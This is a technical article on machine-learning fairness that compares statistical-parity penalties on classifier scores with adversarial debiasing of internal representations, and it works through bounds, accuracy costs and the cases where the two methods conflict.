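# Combining statistical-parity penalties on classifier outputs with adversarial debiasing of representations

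## Two places to intervene: the predictions and the representation

Group fairness concerns whether a classifier's decisions differ between groups of people, as when a loan model approves men more often than women. One set of remedies changes how the classifier trains so that its decisions depend less on group membership. In *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness*, Wan, Zha and colleagues (2021) sort these remedies by where in the model they act. Explicit methods add a term to the training loss that penalizes unfair predictions. Implicit methods try to reduce bias in the internal features the model uses to make predictions, which should make the predictions less biased too. A developer can combine both in one loss, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how each term affects the network during training.

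### The parts of the classifier, and two definitions of fairness

Each person has an input X (a census record, a face photograph, a chest X-ray), a true label Y, which is 0 or 1, and a protected attribute A such as sex or race, which is also 0 or 1 in the simplest case. In a deep classifier, an encoder turns X into a representation Z, a vector of internal features. A head, often a single linear layer, turns Z into a score R between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that Y = 1. The decision Ŷ is 1 if R is above a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. Charpentier (2022), in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models*, calls the use of this intermediate score the subtle part of classification. The score matters here because the usual fairness definitions are about Ŷ, while the training penalties act on R or Z.

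Statistical parity, which *fairret* (2023) credits to Dwork and colleagues, requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. The parity gap measures how far a classifier is from it:

$$\Delta_{DP} = \lvert P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 0) - P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = 1) \rvert$$

Equalised odds instead compares groups among people with the same true label. It requires the groups to have equal true-positive rates (the share of people with Y = 1 who get a positive decision) and equal false-positive rates (the same share among people with Y = 0).

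*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) reports counts that show how the two definitions differ. The counts come from an ordinary logistic regression with no fairness term. It predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using census records from the standard Adult benchmark.

| Adult test set | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5,421 | 10,860 |
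| True label positive | 590 | 3,256 |
| Decision positive | 445 | 2,759 |
| Decision positive, label positive | 325 | 2,062 |
| Decision positive, label negative | 120 | 697 |

The model gives a positive decision to 8.2% of women and 25.4% of men, a parity gap of 17.2 percentage points. The true-positive rates are 55.1% for women and 63.3% for men, and the false-positive rates are 2.5% and 9.2%, so the model also violates equalised odds. The base rates (the share of each group whose true label is positive) are 10.9% and 30.0%, so a classifier that reproduced every label would satisfy equalised odds and still have a parity gap of about 19 points.

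Whether parity is the right target depends on the labels, according to Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) in *Fairness Constraints*. They regard proportional outcomes as a sensible correction when the labels record past decisions that may have been biased against a group. If a developer can trust the labels, however, those labels may explain the difference in outcomes, and parity can mislead. The paper measures parity as a ratio rather than a difference. The "80% rule", which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports, requires one group's positive rate to be at least 80% of the other's. In the table, the ratio is 32%.

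### Why leaving out the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting A from the input usually fails as a remedy, because other features carry some of the same information. Wan and colleagues give the examples of zip code, which correlates with race more strongly in some cities than in others, and vocal pitch, which is an almost perfect proxy for gender. A model learns to use such proxies whenever they help predict the label, as they do when past decisions disadvantaged a group.

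Zhang and colleagues built a toy example in which A is 0 or 1 with equal probability and a hidden quantity v is normally distributed with mean A and variance 1. Two noisy copies of v, called u and w, each add independent noise with variance 1. The label is 1 when w > 0, and the model's inputs are A and u. Ordinary logistic regression learns roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7A), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Deleting A leaves u, which still averages 0 in the group with A = 0 and 1 in the group with A = 1. A rule that accepts everyone with u > 0 therefore accepts 50% of the first group and about 76% of the second.

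When Zhang and colleagues trained the same model for parity, with A still among the inputs, it learned roughly σ(0.6u − 0.6A + 0.6). It achieves parity by, in effect, subtracting A from u, since u − A has the same distribution in both groups. At a threshold of 0.5, the model accepts about 76% of each group.

That solution can be a legal problem. Zafar and colleagues point out that a decision which takes a person's group into account is disparate treatment, even if its purpose is to remove disparate impact (unequal outcomes). They therefore use A only during training, to compute a fairness term, and never when making decisions. Output penalties and representation adversaries both allow this. But without A, u would be the only input left in the toy example, and every rule that accepts people above some cut-off on u favours the group with A = 1.

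### Penalties on the predictions

An output penalty adds a term to the training loss, which becomes L_task + αL_out. L_task is normally the cross-entropy between scores and labels, and α sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for smaller group differences. The parity gap itself cannot serve as L_out because its gradient is almost always zero. Ŷ jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so a tiny change in the network's weights rarely changes any decision. Developers therefore compute the penalty on the scores. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) does so within each mini-batch, without any threshold, and *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) applies its penalty to the network's sigmoid output.

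The main penalties differ in what they compare. In the table below, μ₀ and μ₁ are the two groups' mean scores, and F₀ and F₁ are their cumulative score distributions. R₀ and R₁ are the scores of one person drawn at random from each group, and a prime marks a second, independent draw. The kernel k is a function that measures how similar two values are.

| Penalty | Formula | Compares |
|---|---|---|
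| Squared mean gap | $(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2$ | Means |
| Absolute covariance | $\lvert \mathrm{Cov}(A, R) \rvert$ | Means |
| Mutual information (prejudice remover) | $\sum_{\hat y, a} p(\hat y, a) \log \frac{p(\hat y, a)}{p(\hat y)\,p(a)}$ | Means, if the probabilities are averaged scores |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), squared | $E[k(R_0, R_0')] + E[k(R_1, R_1')] - 2E[k(R_0, R_1)]$ | Whole distributions, with a Gaussian kernel |
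| Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) | $\frac{1}{N^2}\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)$ | Whole distributions, with Gaussian kernels |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | $\int_0^1 \lvert F_0(\tau) - F_1(\tau) \rvert \, d\tau$ | Whole distributions |

The covariance penalty goes back to Zafar and colleagues, who used the covariance between A and a person's signed distance from the decision boundary. They chose it because the 80% rule is not a convex function of the model's parameters and this covariance is, at least for linear models, which makes training tractable. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, put the prediction in place of the distance, since the boundary of a deep network is hard to obtain. If a share p of people belong to group 1, a line of algebra gives

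$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, R) = p(1 - p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

so for a binary attribute the covariance penalty is just the absolute mean gap, rescaled. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the groups are equal in size and 0.09 when one of them makes up a tenth of the data. The same α therefore has about a third of the force in the second case, which is worth knowing before copying a weight from one dataset to another.

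The prejudice remover, which the *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) counts among the first contributions of this kind, penalises the mutual information between prediction and attribute. If the mutual information is summed over the two classes, and the probability of a positive prediction in a group is the average score in that group, then the penalty depends on the scores only through the group means μ₀ and μ₁. It compares score distributions only if the sum runs over many score values.

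Mean-based penalties can be zero even when a classifier accepts two groups at different rates. Suppose half of group 0 scores 0.2 and the other half 0.8, while everyone in group 1 scores 0.5. Both means are 0.5, so the mean-based penalties are all zero, but a threshold of 0.6 accepts half of group 0 and nobody in group 1. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) makes the general point that equal expected predictions are equivalent to parity when the predictions are binary, but weaker than parity when they are continuous.

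The stronger condition is that R be independent of A. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, call this strong demographic parity because it implies parity at every threshold. They also prove that the Wasserstein-1 distance between two groups' scores equals the parity gap averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. In the example above, the distance is 0.3 because the gap is 50 percentage points for every threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 and zero elsewhere. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) relies on the same relationship. Jiang and colleagues note a practical advantage of the distance, which is that it remains well defined when two samples of scores share no values, as is normal with finite data.

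Kernel penalties are another way to compare whole distributions. MMD is small when scores are, on average, as similar across groups as within them. The kernel determines which differences MMD detects. With the plain product k(r, r′) = rr′, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₀)², the squared mean gap again, while a Gaussian kernel responds to any difference between the distributions. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) tests both mean and Gaussian MMD as penalties on clinical risk scores. HSIC is the MMD between the joint distribution of R and A and the distribution they would have if they were independent. In its formula, K and L hold the pairwise similarities of the N scores and of the N attribute values, and H is a matrix that subtracts averages. Since HSIC needs only a similarity between attribute values, it also works when A is continuous,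 like age, or has many categories.

On real data, the advantage of distribution-wide penalties over the mean-gap penalty can be hard to detect. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, trained a network on Adult with sex as the protected attribute and measured a parity gap of 16.5 points without a penalty. The mean-gap penalty reduced it to 1.3 points, the prejudice remover to 0.7 and HSIC to 2.7. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to between 81.8% and 82.9%. Each penalty's weight was tuned separately, so I would not rank them on differences this small, but matching means was enough to close most of the gap in the decisions. The argument for comparing distributions is stronger when the decision threshold may change after training.

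### An adversary on the representation

A penalty on R constrains one number per person, but Z contains many numbers, and a developer who wants to remove group information from all of them needs a way to detect it. The representation adversary is a second network that learns to detect this information. The technique comes from domain adaptation, which aims to make features look alike across two sources of data, such as reviews of books and reviews of kitchen appliances. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) and *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) set out the method. Fairness researchers replace the data source with the protected attribute.

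The adversary takes Z and outputs Â, its estimated probability that A = 1. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy:

$$L_{adv} = -E[A \log \hat A + (1 - A)\log(1 - \hat A)]$$

Write θ_E, θ_H and φ for the parameters of the encoder, the head and the adversary. Training then looks for a solution to

$$\min_{\theta_E, \theta_H} \max_{\varphi} \; L_{task}(\theta_E, \theta_H) - \beta L_{adv}(\theta_E, \varphi)$$

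The adversary's parameters φ occur only in L_adv, which has a minus sign in front of it, so maximising over φ means making the adversary as accurate as possible. Minimising over θ_E pulls the other way, towards a Z from which even a good adversary predicts A badly. One round of training runs as follows:

1. The encoder computes Z for a batch of people, the head computes R from Z, and the adversary computes Â from Z.
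2. With the encoder fixed, a gradient step on φ lowers L_adv.
3. A gradient step on θ_H lowers L_task.
4. With the adversary fixed, a gradient step on θ_E lowers L_task − βL_adv.

Some implementations take several adversary steps for each encoder step to keep L_adv close to its minimum. Others compute all the gradients in a single backward pass by placing a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer leaves Z unchanged on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by a negative number (−λ in the 2014 paper, where λ corresponds to β) before the gradient reaches the encoder. The adversary's own parameters still get the ordinary gradient. Without the reversal, gradient descent would update both networks to lower L_adv, which would make Z more informative about A.

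The adversary can be thought of as a distance that the network learns rather than one the developer specifies. Dai and Wang show that against the best possible adversary, the encoder minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance, between the groups' distributions of Z. This divergence is zero only under marginal invariance, when Z has the same distribution in every group, and then anything computed from Z alone also has the same distribution in every group.

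Real adversaries are weaker than the best possible one because they have limited capacity and the two networks may never converge. Zhang and colleagues, whose adversary has a different input but trains in the same back-and-forth way, call the procedure "hard to get right and often touchy". A high L_adv at the end of training is therefore weak evidence that Z contains nothing about A. The encoder may instead have encoded A in a way that this particular adversary cannot exploit.

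The usual check is a probe, a new classifier trained on the frozen representations. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* gives an early example. It labels each representation with its source, splits the collection in half, trains linear classifiers on one half and takes the lowest error ε that any of them achieves on the other. The quantity 2(1 − 2ε) is 0 when the classifiers do no better than chance and 2 when they separate the sources perfectly. Adversarial training lowered this quantity compared with an ordinary network. However, a linear probe detects only linear traces, so a more flexible one may recover A where it fails. When the groups differ in size, a probe can also exceed 50% accuracy by always guessing the larger group. Two thirds of the people in the Adult test set are men, so a probe with 67% accuracy may be doing no better than always guessing "male".

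### Two methods called adversarial debiasing

"Adversarial debiasing" can refer to a design where the adversary receives the representation Z or one where it receives the model's output. Zhang and colleagues use the second. To enforce parity, their adversary tries to predict A from the model's score before thresholding. For equalised odds, it also receives the true label. Their method is therefore an output penalty with a learned formula, and the distinction between means and distributions still applies. An adversary that can only fit a straight line removes the linear relationship between score and attribute, while a more flexible one can respond to any difference between the groups' score distributions.

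Their update rule has an extra refinement. With W for the classifier's weights, L_P for its task loss and L_A for the adversary's loss, the classifier descends along

$$\nabla_W L_P - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A$$

The last term raises the adversary's loss. The middle term removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, because otherwise a step that improves the predictions might also lower the adversary's loss.

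On Adult, they aimed for equalised odds and nearly achieved it. True-positive rates were 55.4% for women and 56.5% for men, and false-positive rates were 6.5% and 7.0%, while accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The parity gap shrank from 17.2 points to 10.0, but most of it had to remain because the base rates differed so much. In early runs, training got stuck in local minima, often closer to parity than to equalised odds, until they raised α steadily during training.

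Other researchers use "adversarial debiasing" for an adversary on Z. Dai and Wang use it this way and list the method of Zhang and colleagues separately, as a discriminator on the estimated probability. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) also uses the phrase this way, for an adversarial loss meant to suppress demographic information in a shared representation. Liu and colleagues cite Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell for adversaries that work on encoded representations, although the adversary in that paper works on the classifier's output. Anyone comparing published results for "adversarial debiasing" has to check each adversary's input.

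### Both terms in one loss

With the adversary on Z and a penalty on R, the combined objective is

$$\min_{\theta_E, \theta_H} \max_{\varphi} \; L_{task}(\theta_E, \theta_H) + \alpha L_{out}(\theta_E, \theta_H) - \beta L_{adv}(\theta_E, \varphi)$$

Setting β = 0 leaves only the output penalty, and setting α = 0 leaves only the adversary. Because α multiplies a gap between scores and β multiplies a cross-entropy, α = β does not give the two terms equal influence. Some papers, including *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, write the adversarial loss with a plus sign. This formula removes group information only if a gradient reversal layer, or something equivalent, flips the gradient's sign before it reaches the encoder.

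The parameters in brackets show where each gradient goes:

| Parameters | Direction of the gradient step |
|---|---|
| Encoder, θ_E | Lowers L_task + αL_out − βL_adv |
| Head, θ_H | Lowers L_task + αL_out |
| Adversary, φ | Lowers L_adv |

The output penalty reaches the head directly and the encoder through the head. Outside the adversary itself, the adversary's signal reaches only the encoder.

The route through the head narrows what the output penalty can do to Z. Take a linear head, R = σ(w·Z + b), where w is a vector of weights and b a constant. By the chain rule, the gradient of L_out with respect to one person's Z is

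$$\frac{\partial L_{out}}{\partial Z} = \frac{\partial L_{out}}{\partial R} \, R(1 - R)\, w$$

The gradient of the output penalty with respect to the representation Z always points along w, the linear head's weight vector, either forwards or backwards. Suppose Z has two features, the head puts all its weight on the first, and the second is an exact copy of the protected attribute A. The penalty has no gradient on the second feature, so parity can hold perfectly while a probe recovers A for every person. An adversary would put its weight on the second feature, and the reversed gradient would push the encoder to erase it.

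The adversary is limited too, because L_adv does not constrain the head. If training stops with a slight difference between the groups remaining in Z, the head can give that difference a large weight, and L_task favors doing so whenever the difference helps predict Y. Where many people score close to the threshold, a small shift in Z can then become a large gap in decisions. The output penalty acts on w directly and can keep that weight small.

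## What each constraint guarantees, and when the two conflict

If the representation adversary succeeds completely and achieves marginal invariance, the output penalty has nothing left to do. Suppose the head reads only Z and uses one threshold for everyone. Let h(z) be 1 if the head accepts people whose representation is z, and 0 if it rejects them. The share of group a that gets a positive decision is then

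$$P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) = \sum_z h(z)\, P(Z = z \mid A = a)$$

with an integral in place of the sum if Z is continuous. The factor h(z) is the same for both groups because the head does not use A. Under marginal invariance the factor P(Z = z | A = a) is the same too, so the two shares are equal and the parity gap is zero. The argument puts no condition on h. It therefore covers any head that someone might later train on Z, even one built to discriminate. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, state this as a proposition, with the proviso that neither the head nor the threshold uses A. The scores R inherit the invariance in the same way, so every output penalty is zero as well, whether it compares means or whole distributions.

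### How much a nearly invariant representation guarantees

In practice, some difference between the groups' representations remains. The total variation distance measures it:

$$TV = \max_S \, \lvert P(Z \in S \mid A = 0) - P(Z \in S \mid A = 1) \rvert$$

Here S ranges over all sets of representations. The distance is 0 when the groups' distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. Any head picks out one such set, namely the representations it accepts, and its parity gap is the difference between the groups' shares in that set. No head's gap can exceed the maximum over all sets:

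$$\Delta_{DP} \le TV$$

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) and *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) both give this inequality.

The accuracy of the best possible adversary gives the same distance. Take an adversary that guesses A = 1 whenever Z lies in S. It is right about a share P(Z ∈ S | A = 1) of group 1 and a share 1 − P(Z ∈ S | A = 0) of group 0. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

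$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + P(Z \in S \mid A = 1) - P(Z \in S \mid A = 0)\right]$$

With the best choice of S, this equals (1 + TV)/2. So if no classifier can tell the groups apart with more than 55% balanced accuracy, no head can have a parity gap above 10 points. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, prove the equivalent result for the balanced error rate, which is one minus the balanced accuracy. They also show that a head can reach the bound by accepting a person whenever the probability of A = 1 given Z is at least group 1's share of the population.

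The adversary's training loss is harder to interpret than its accuracy, because it can level off only 1% below the loss from guessing while the groups' acceptance rates still differ by an amount most developers would care about. McNamara and colleagues give a second bound that uses the conditional entropy of A given Z, which is the lowest cross-entropy any adversary can achieve. With equal groups, an adversary that always answers "50%" has a loss of 0.693. If the best adversary lowers this to 0.686, the bound still allows a gap of about 12 points. A gap that large occurs, for example, when Z takes two equally common values, and 56% of the people with one value belong to group 1, against 44% with the other. A head that accepts only people with the first value then accepts 56% of group 1 and 44% of group 0.

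All of this assumes the best possible adversary, which is not available in practice. Madras and colleagues warn that relying on a weak adversary leads people to underestimate how unfair later classifiers can be. McNamara and colleagues add that a developer who cares only about accuracy has an incentive to test with a weak learner, because it makes the representation look fair. One response is to restrict the encoder so that its representations are simple enough to analyse. *FARE* (2022) does this, then uses a finite dataset to compute an upper limit that, with high probability, no later classifier's parity gap exceeds.

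A small TV also does little to limit the ratio of positive rates, which the 80% rule uses. With a TV of 0.02, a head could accept 2% of one group and nobody in the other, a gap of two points and a ratio of zero. To limit the ratio, McNamara and colleagues need to cap the probability of A = 1 at every value of Z.

Parity in the outputs does not guarantee that the groups have similar distributions of Z. If Z contains an exact copy of A that the head ignores, parity can hold while TV is 1. Networks trained with only an output penalty do tend to retain strong group information in Z, as *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* found for gender in face classifiers. The output penalty controls the difference between the groups only on the set of representations that the current head accepts, while the adversary is meant to control it on every set.

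### What each term can miss

Real adversaries are imperfect, so an output penalty can reduce group differences that they miss. Suppose Z has two features, each equal to 1 or −1. In group 1 the features always agree, with half the group at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1). In group 0 they always disagree, also split evenly. Both features average zero in both groups, so an adversary that is a plain logistic regression can do no better than predict 50% for everyone. It puts zero weight on both features, and the encoder gets no gradient from it.

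A linear head can still exploit the difference. Let its score be σ(4z₁ + 4z₂ − 4), where z₁ and z₂ are the features. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepts only people with (1, 1), who make up half of group 1 and none of group 0. The mean score is 0.49 for group 1 and 0.02 for group 0, so even the simplest output penalty, the squared difference between the two means, is far from zero and pushes the head's weights down. An adversary with a hidden layer could also have detected this difference, but a developer does not know in advance how large the adversary must be.

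The reverse can happen when the penalty compares only means. The classifier described earlier gives everyone in one group a score of 0.5 and splits the other group evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, so the mean gap is zero but the parity gap can reach 50 points. The groups have no scores in common, so TV is 1, and an adversary flexible enough to learn that a score of 0.5 identifies one group would be right every time. Its reversed gradient would push the encoder to bring the two distributions together.

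Menon and Williamson (2017) similarly point out in *The cost of fairness in classification* that, for training penalties in general, a good value of the smooth substitute does not guarantee that the final classifier is fair. A penalty on whole distributions, such as the Wasserstein-1 distance, would also detect the problem, without the second network that an adversary requires. For a single head, I think such a penalty is usually the simpler option to try first.

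### What parity costs in accuracy

Neither constraint can avoid a loss of accuracy if the groups' base rates differ and the labels are predictable. Write e₀ and e₁ for the error rates in the two groups, π₀ and π₁ for the base rates, and p₀ and p₁ for the positive-decision rates. Within a group, the positive-decision rate can differ from the base rate only if some decisions are wrong, so

$$\lvert p_a - \pi_a \rvert \le e_a$$

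By the triangle inequality, the distance from π₀ to π₁ is at most the length of a detour through p₀ and p₁:

$$\lvert \pi_0 - \pi_1 \rvert \le \lvert \pi_0 - p_0 \rvert + \lvert p_0 - p_1 \rvert + \lvert p_1 - \pi_1 \rvert \le e_0 + \Delta_{DP} + e_1$$

Rearranging gives the bound:

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge \lvert \pi_0 - \pi_1 \rvert - \Delta_{DP}$$

Zhao and Gordon prove the bound this way. Parikh and colleagues also credit the exact-parity case to McNamara, Ong and Williamson's *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (2019). The bound holds for every training method because the derivation does not depend on how the model is trained.

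Under exact parity, at least one group has an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates. The bound does not determine which group, and the average error can be low even when all the errors fall on a small group. On the Adult test set, where the base rates are 10.9% for women and 30.0% for men, the two error rates must add up to at least 19.1 points. Since women are a third of the people, the lowest possible average error is 6.4%. With access to every label, a model could reach this minimum by giving positive decisions to about 1,000 women whose recorded income is below $50,000. If the recorded labels are biased, some of these "errors" may be corrections the developer wanted.

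Zhao and Gordon also show that invariance brings the groups' error rates closer together when the best decision rule is nearly the same in both groups and the labels contain little noise.

How close a model can get to the bound depends on whether it can infer A. For example, if two groups of equal size have base rates of 0.3 and 0.6, and the features determine Y exactly, then exact parity requires e₀ + e₁ ≥ 0.3, so the average error is at least 15%. A model that knows A can reach this minimum by accepting all the positives in group 0 and a random half of those in group 1. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 30%, and the error rate is zero in group 0 and 30% in group 1. The model could also accept 60% of each group, which moves all the errors to group 0, or any percentage in between.

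Now suppose the features reveal Y and nothing more about A. The model can only accept people with Y = 1 with some probability s and people with Y = 0 with some probability t. Its positive rate in group a is π_a s + (1 − π_a)t, so the parity gap is

$$\Delta_{DP} = \lvert \pi_0 - \pi_1 \rvert \, \lvert s - t \rvert = 0.3\, \lvert s - t \rvert$$

Parity forces s = t, which means that the decision ignores the label altogether. Since 45% of people have Y = 1, the best such rule is to reject everyone, with an error of 45%. The same formula gives the lowest error for intermediate gaps:

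| Parity gap allowed | Lowest average error if the model can infer A | Lowest average error if the features reveal only Y |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 0% | 0% |
| 20 points | 5% | 15% |
| 10 points | 10% | 30% |
| 0 points | 15% | 45% |

Enforcing parity reduces accuracy three times as much for the model that cannot infer A. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue similarly in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that if a model's inputs contain no information about the protected attribute, it can reach parity only through a trivial rule such as accepting everyone or nobody. In this example, the model has no information about A beyond what the label carries.

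Error rises linearly in the table because the features determine Y, so each changed decision is an error. When labels are uncertain, a developer can start by changing the decisions that were close calls. Menon and Williamson prove that the lowest achievable error is a convex function of the fairness required, so each further point of parity adds at least as much error as the one before. With noisy labels, the minimum error can also lie above the triangle-inequality bound. For classifiers that use A, *Fair and Optimal Classification via Postprocessing* shows that this minimum equals the optimal value of a Wasserstein barycentre problem, the problem of finding a single distribution to which all the groups can be shifted with the least total movement.

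### Why the most accurate fair classifier uses different thresholds

Let η be the probability that a person's label is positive, given all the model's inputs, including A. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule accepts everyone with η of at least 0.5. Suppose this rule accepts more of group 1 than of group 0. To close the gap, the developer has to reject some people in group 1 whom the rule accepted, accept some people in group 0 whom it rejected, or both. Changing one person's decision adds |2η − 1| expected errors, which is 0.1 for someone with η = 0.45 and 0.8 for someone with η = 0.1. The changes that add the fewest errors are those for people with η nearest 0.5, and making these changes first amounts to raising the threshold for group 1 and lowering it for group 0.

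Lipton and colleagues prove that the best rule has this form, both for exact parity and for a limit on the gap or on the ratio of positive rates. Menon and Williamson derive formulas for the thresholds. If p is the share of people in group 1, the version for the parity gap is

$$t_0 = \tfrac{1}{2} - \lambda p, \qquad t_1 = \tfrac{1}{2} + \lambda (1 - p)$$

where λ sets how strongly the rule favours parity. With equal groups and λ = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6.

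If A is not an input, the threshold depends on how likely the person is to belong to group 1. In this case η is the probability of a positive label given the features x alone, and the rule accepts a person when

$$\eta(x) > \tfrac{1}{2} + \lambda\left[P(A = 1 \mid x) - p\right]$$

With the same λ, someone whose features imply an 80% chance of being in group 1 has a threshold of 0.56. *Optimal Group Fair Classifiers from Linear Post-Processing* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) extends this kind of correction to more than two classes, again using predicted group membership when true membership is unavailable. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds the same kind of person-by-person correction for several protected attributes at once.

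If the features identify A with certainty, a model that never receives A can reproduce the group-specific thresholds exactly. Otherwise it has to use proxies, and Lipton and colleagues prove that it can never be more accurate than the group-specific rule with the same positive rates. They illustrate the side effects with simulated hiring data, in which past hiring depended only on work experience and men had more experience. A classifier trained for parity without A as an input came close to parity by using hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom the unconstrained classifier would have hired and helped some long-haired men. Group-specific thresholds avoid this because they select the people in each group who are most likely to have a positive label.

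The proofs by Lipton and colleagues assume that η varies smoothly, so that a threshold can pick out any desired share of a group. If many people share the same η, the best rule may have to randomise. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives a small example. Everyone in one group has the same features, and 75% of them have positive labels. Half of the other group shares those features, and 50% of that half have positive labels. The rest of that group has different features and only negative labels. The only fixed rules that satisfy parity accept everyone or reject everyone, and each is wrong half the time. Accepting a random half of the first group and the half of the second group with the shared features lowers the error to 37.5%. Agarwal and Deshpande acknowledge the drawback that the same person may get different decisions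 on different occasions.

### Why the two constraints need not conflict

The output penalty favors networks that infer group membership, because group-specific thresholds make parity easier to achieve. This need not conflict with the adversarial term, which penalizes information about A only in Z. The encoder can use A, or whatever it can infer about A, to compute Z, as long as Z retains none of that information.

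Statistical parity and marginal invariance do not conflict when there is one task and the encoder can compute any function. The encoder can then output Z, the 0-or-1 decision of the most accurate rule that satisfies parity. Both groups have the same share of 1s, so Z is marginally invariant, and the head can copy Z without losing accuracy. No other invariant representation allows higher accuracy, because every head on an invariant representation also satisfies parity. *Incentives Needed for Low-Cost Fair Lateral Data Reuse* (Maio and Chaintreau, 2020) uses this construction to prove that, for a single user of the data, hiding A reduces accuracy no more than parity alone does.

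The argument extends to approximate fairness. When Z is a binary decision, TV equals the parity gap. If the developer tolerates a gap of ε, the output of the best classifier within that limit can again serve as the representation, with a TV of at most ε. Conversely, any head on a representation with a TV of at most ε has a gap of at most ε. The lowest error is therefore the same under both constraints for every ε. In the example with base rates of 0.3 and 0.6, the lowest error under either exact parity or exact invariance is 15% if the encoder can infer A and 45% if the features reveal only Y.

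Z can carry more than one bit without revealing A. Maio and Chaintreau describe a university whose applicants come from two groups with different score distributions. The encoder replaces each score with the applicant's percentile within their own group. Percentiles have the same distribution in both groups, so Z reveals nothing about A, and a single cut-off at the 80th percentile admits the top fifth of each group. This cut-off corresponds to a different original score in each group. The encoder needs A to compute the percentiles, but the head can apply the cut-off without it. More generally, Agarwal and Deshpande prove that an encoder allowed to use A and randomise can produce a representation on which the best classifier is as accurate as the best parity classifier on the original data.

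Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* that the one-bit solution is a reason to distrust the usual evaluations. If researchers test a representation on only one task, they could replace it with the classifier's binary prediction and report the same accuracy and parity gap. Such a test cannot distinguish a rich representation that hides A from an ordinary fair classifier.

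### Where conflicts come from

An adversary can be placed too early in the network. The group-dependent correction has to happen before the layer that the adversary reads, because the information it needs is gone after that. Suppose that in the example with base rates of 0.3 and 0.6, the inputs reveal both Y and A, and the layers below the adversary pass both on and leave the correction to the head. The head could then reach parity at 15% error. But adversarial training penalizes Z for containing A, and also for containing Y, because the label helps predict the group. If the early layers cannot learn to make the correction themselves, Z becomes invariant only when it has lost the label too, and the error rises to 45%. Placing the adversary on the last layer gives the encoder the most layers in which to make the correction. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* raises but does not answer the question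 of whether networks trained in this way still distinguish the groups in their earlier layers.

A limited encoder has the same problem wherever the adversary is placed. For example, suppose a table has one column for Y and one for A, and the encoder can only keep or delete columns. It cannot compute a fair decision, so it has to delete both columns to achieve invariance. A head with an output penalty could keep both and combine them. Real encoders are more flexible, but a small network, or a large one with frozen weights, may still be unable to make the correction. The restricted encoders that make a certificate possible in *FARE* may reduce accuracy for the same reason.

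Once several tasks share one Z, it can no longer be the fair decision for all of them. Maio and Chaintreau show this with four people and two tasks:

| Person | Group | Label in task 1 | Label in task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| z | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both tasks, half of each group has a positive label, so a classifier that got every label right would satisfy parity. But to hide A, the representation has to make each member of group 0 indistinguishable from a member of group 1. Pairing w with y and x with z allows perfect accuracy on task 1, but in task 2 the members of each pair have different labels, so any classifier makes two mistakes. Pairing w with z and x with y moves the two mistakes to task 1. Invariance therefore forces two mistakes in eight decisions, while separate output penalties would force none.

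Maio and Chaintreau prove that when every task has independent random labels, the expected cost of parity grows in proportion to the number of tasks, while the additional cost of hiding A grows at least exponentially. Independent labels are an extreme assumption, and related tasks should conflict less. Pouget and colleagues find this pattern in practice, with representations that work reasonably well on tasks close to the training task and worse on tasks only weakly related to it.

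Optimisation can fail even where a good joint solution exists. While the correction still happens in the head, the output penalty can push the encoder to make A easier to read from Z, even as the adversary pushes it to erase A. The two terms also share a bad solution. If Z is the same for everyone, the adversary can only guess and the scores are identical, so both fairness terms are optimal and only the task loss discourages this solution. An output penalty alone can cause this. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* reports that networks could collapse to nearly constant predictions when the penalty's weight was too large. Adding an adversary without lowering that weight increases the pull towards the constant solution.

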